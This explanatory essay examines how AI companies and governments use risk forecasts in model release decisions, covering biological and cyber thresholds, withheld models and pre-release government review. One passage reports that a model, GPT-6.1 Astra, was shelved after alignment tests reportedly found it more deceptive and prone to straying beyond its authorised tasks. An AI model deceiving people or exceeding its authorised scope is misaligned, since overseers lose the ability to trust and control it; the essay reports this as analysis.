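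The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its older safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had crossed the biological threshold, so it added the stronger safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed it. The policy didn't require a precise forecast. Anthropic would have made the same decision whether its staff put the chance of a crossing at 5% or 60%, because they couldn't have ruled it out in either case.

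The later laboratory trial of novices doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit and the company had said only that it was uncertain.

In the system card for its deep research tool, published in February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its High threshold soon. It repeated the warning in June. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices such help. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

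OpenAI's warnings are probably the best public example of a forecast that helped with a release, because the company had several months to prepare safeguards before it needed them. But they are weak evidence that OpenAI forecasts well, because it was predicting its own decision under a definition it had written and could make the prediction come true by being cautious. The outside forecasters who gave a High rating a 30% chance had no control over that decision.

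The two companies' definitions also affect how experts should answer questions about uplift. OpenAI's governance framework compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons, uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from dismissing a dangerous model by arguing that last year's was nearly as helpful. But two virologists who agree completely about a new model could still give different forecasts if they use different baselines. One who compares it with today's free chatbots might give it a 2% chance of adding significant help, while one who compares it with the tools of 2021 might say 20%.

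### Mythos, Astra and the higher thresholds

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, mainly because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It had direct evidence of the model's ability, because Mythos had already found serious, previously unknown flaws.

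The case for limiting access to Mythos still depended on forecasts of how attackers would use the model, how quickly defenders could repair their systems and when a rival would release something similar. Tests of the model can't show when the repairs will be finished or when the rival model will arrive. A limited release could prevent most of the harm if defenders need three months and a comparable model is a year away, but it would achieve much less if they need two years and the comparable model arrives in three months.

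Forecasters then treated Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence about what governments would do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on its panel who expected early government restrictions on a release saw the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions argued that governments have less reason to act when companies restrain themselves. Both arguments are reasonable, so the decision may have had little net effect on the panel's median forecast.

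In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework at the same time and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

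The early judgement was useful for preparation, but no one can score its accuracy because "might reach" would also have been correct if Astra had fallen short. If OpenAI had published a 60% forecast in August, readers could have started tracking the accuracy of its forecasts. They would also have known whether the company thought reaching the threshold was likely or only possible when it decided to take on the monitoring.

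System cards contain few judgements that outsiders could score. The specialists' 0-to-4 ratings of Mythos 5.1 can't be converted into a probability of harm. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to being scorable because its question had a three-month deadline. However, a survey of colleagues is easy to influence.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher biological threshold, CB-2. Under the company's policy, this threshold concerns whether a model could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes make a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. The model might do so by replacing specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Developers cannot ethically test this by having such teams make weapons, so they have to combine tests of parts of the work with expert opinion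 about the rest.

Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a step change in advance. Such a change could occur in a project that requires a long chain of tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a model has a 70% chance of supplying the expertise for each. If the steps are independent, it has only a 3% chance of supplying the expertise for all ten. At 90% per step, that chance rises to 35%. Tests of the whole project would show the model going from nearly useless to dangerous, even if tests of each step would have revealed the improvement earlier. But evaluators can't safely test every step of making a new weapon, so they may miss an improvement in a critical step.

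A wrong forecast about this threshold would affect Anthropic's actions less than the threshold's importance suggests. The company already applies its stronger safeguards because of the lower threshold. If a model crosses the higher one, the company plans to apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. It recommends that the industry as a whole meet a much higher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to reliably get round a model's safeguards, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone. The harm from a forecast that is too low therefore depends on how well the existing safeguards protect against expert teams.

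Test results more directly influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in September that the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI had observed the behaviour it objected to, so it didn't have to estimate whether a novice could use the model's advice or how many criminals would try. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

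Even this decision assumed that a model's behaviour in tests is evidence of how it will behave after release. But that inference requires far fewer steps than predicting an epidemic from a virology score, and it depends less on expert judgement about people. Developers can more easily act without a forecast when the danger comes from what the model does by itself.

### What governments see and decide

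A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough for automated tests and a panel of specialists, but in the trial of novices the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. When assessing biological uplift, officials would therefore lack much the same evidence as developers, and would have to rely on expert judgement or earlier trials of weaker models.

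The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew both models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

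In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials ask experts for probabilities, run their own tests or largely accept what developers give them. They also can't tell what level of risk would make the government object, which makes its decisions harder to forecast than a company's.

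The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If no restriction has occurred by 2028, these figures imply a one-in-three chance of one by 2030, since 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points fall in that period. Some panellists who expected early action pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026.

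The action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 didn't meet the institute's criteria, but the institute said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 did. The event that the median expert expected around 2030 happened in 2026 if a government request counts as a restriction, but the forecast is still unresolved if only a formal order counts. Someone using the panel's 50% estimate to plan a product launch would need to know which definition applies, because a request can delay a launch as effectively as an order.

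European officials receive more information under the Code, some of which could help them check forecasts. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed supplementing pre-release tests with data on how people use released models. If a developer had forecast that its filters would stop 95% of dangerous requests, such data could show whether they did. The data would be less useful for rare harms, because most forecasters expect a year without an attack anyway.

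The same meeting covered clauses that might let a company change its safety approach if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. Google, for example, considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public when it judges how much risk its own release would add. This is sensible, since a second model may add little to what attackers can already do. But a company could use an inflated estimate of a rival model's abilities to justify weaker safeguards, and regulators would need evidence about both models to check the comparison.

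### Does forecasting change decisions?

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says its work has informed decisions about AI companies' safety policies and it has advised senior American national security officials. Most details are confidential. The institute's funders have seen more of the evidence, but outsiders can't judge how much influence the institute had or whether the decisions improved.

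One of the more detailed public examples of forecasts influencing a decision concerns research funding, so it provides no evidence about release decisions. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggested that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate, and that progress on them would do little to resolve disagreements about AI's effects. According to the institute's head, the forecasts helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better benchmarks. The forecasts were too low but still useful, because the funder only needed to know that the benchmarks wouldn't last.

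Critics argue that forecasters have had ample time and money to prove the field's value. One of them, a highly ranked forecaster, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He sees few decisions that it has demonstrably improved, and compares it to blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts went looking for problems to solve. The institute's head, who has an obvious interest in disagreeing, acknowledges that the field has had far less impact than he had hoped and that fitting forecasts to decision-makers' needs is still difficult.

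Another objection is that the forecasts' influence may have done harm. If superforecasters underestimate the dangers of AI, companies that follow their advice may adopt safeguards that are too weak. The institute's head replies that superforecasters and domain experts have mostly agreed about biological and cyber risks. That answers the charge that the institute chose a group unusually unconcerned about AI risk, but both groups could still be wrong. They were both wrong about the laboratory trial, although that error would have encouraged too much caution.

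He also argues that the most useful forecasts for decision-makers are conditional ones about policies, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. The institute's biological survey included a forecast of how much two kinds of measure together would reduce the risk of an epidemic. A developer could use such a forecast to compare safeguards even if the experts had overestimated the risk both with and without them. But it would need a separate estimate for each measure, because one of those in the survey was a law on DNA sales, which an AI company cannot enact.

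No company appears to have publicly cited an outside forecast as its reason for any of the release decisions described here. This favours the critics only slightly, because forecasts could have influenced the decisions through confidential advice. Suppose the chance of seeing no public mention would be 90% if forecasts had influenced the decisions and 100% if they had not. Someone who began with a 50% belief in their influence should then lower it to about 47%.

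Companies could produce better evidence of whether forecasts influence release decisions without revealing the forecasts. Before reading a panel's answers, the people responsible for a release could write down which safeguards they plan to use, then record whether the answers changed their plan. An outside reviewer could publish the number of changes across 20 releases. If there were several, outsiders would know that forecasts had influenced decisions, but they would still need to know what happened afterwards to judge whether the changes were improvements. A company that made no changes would have good reason to spend its forecasting money on something else, such as another uplift trial.
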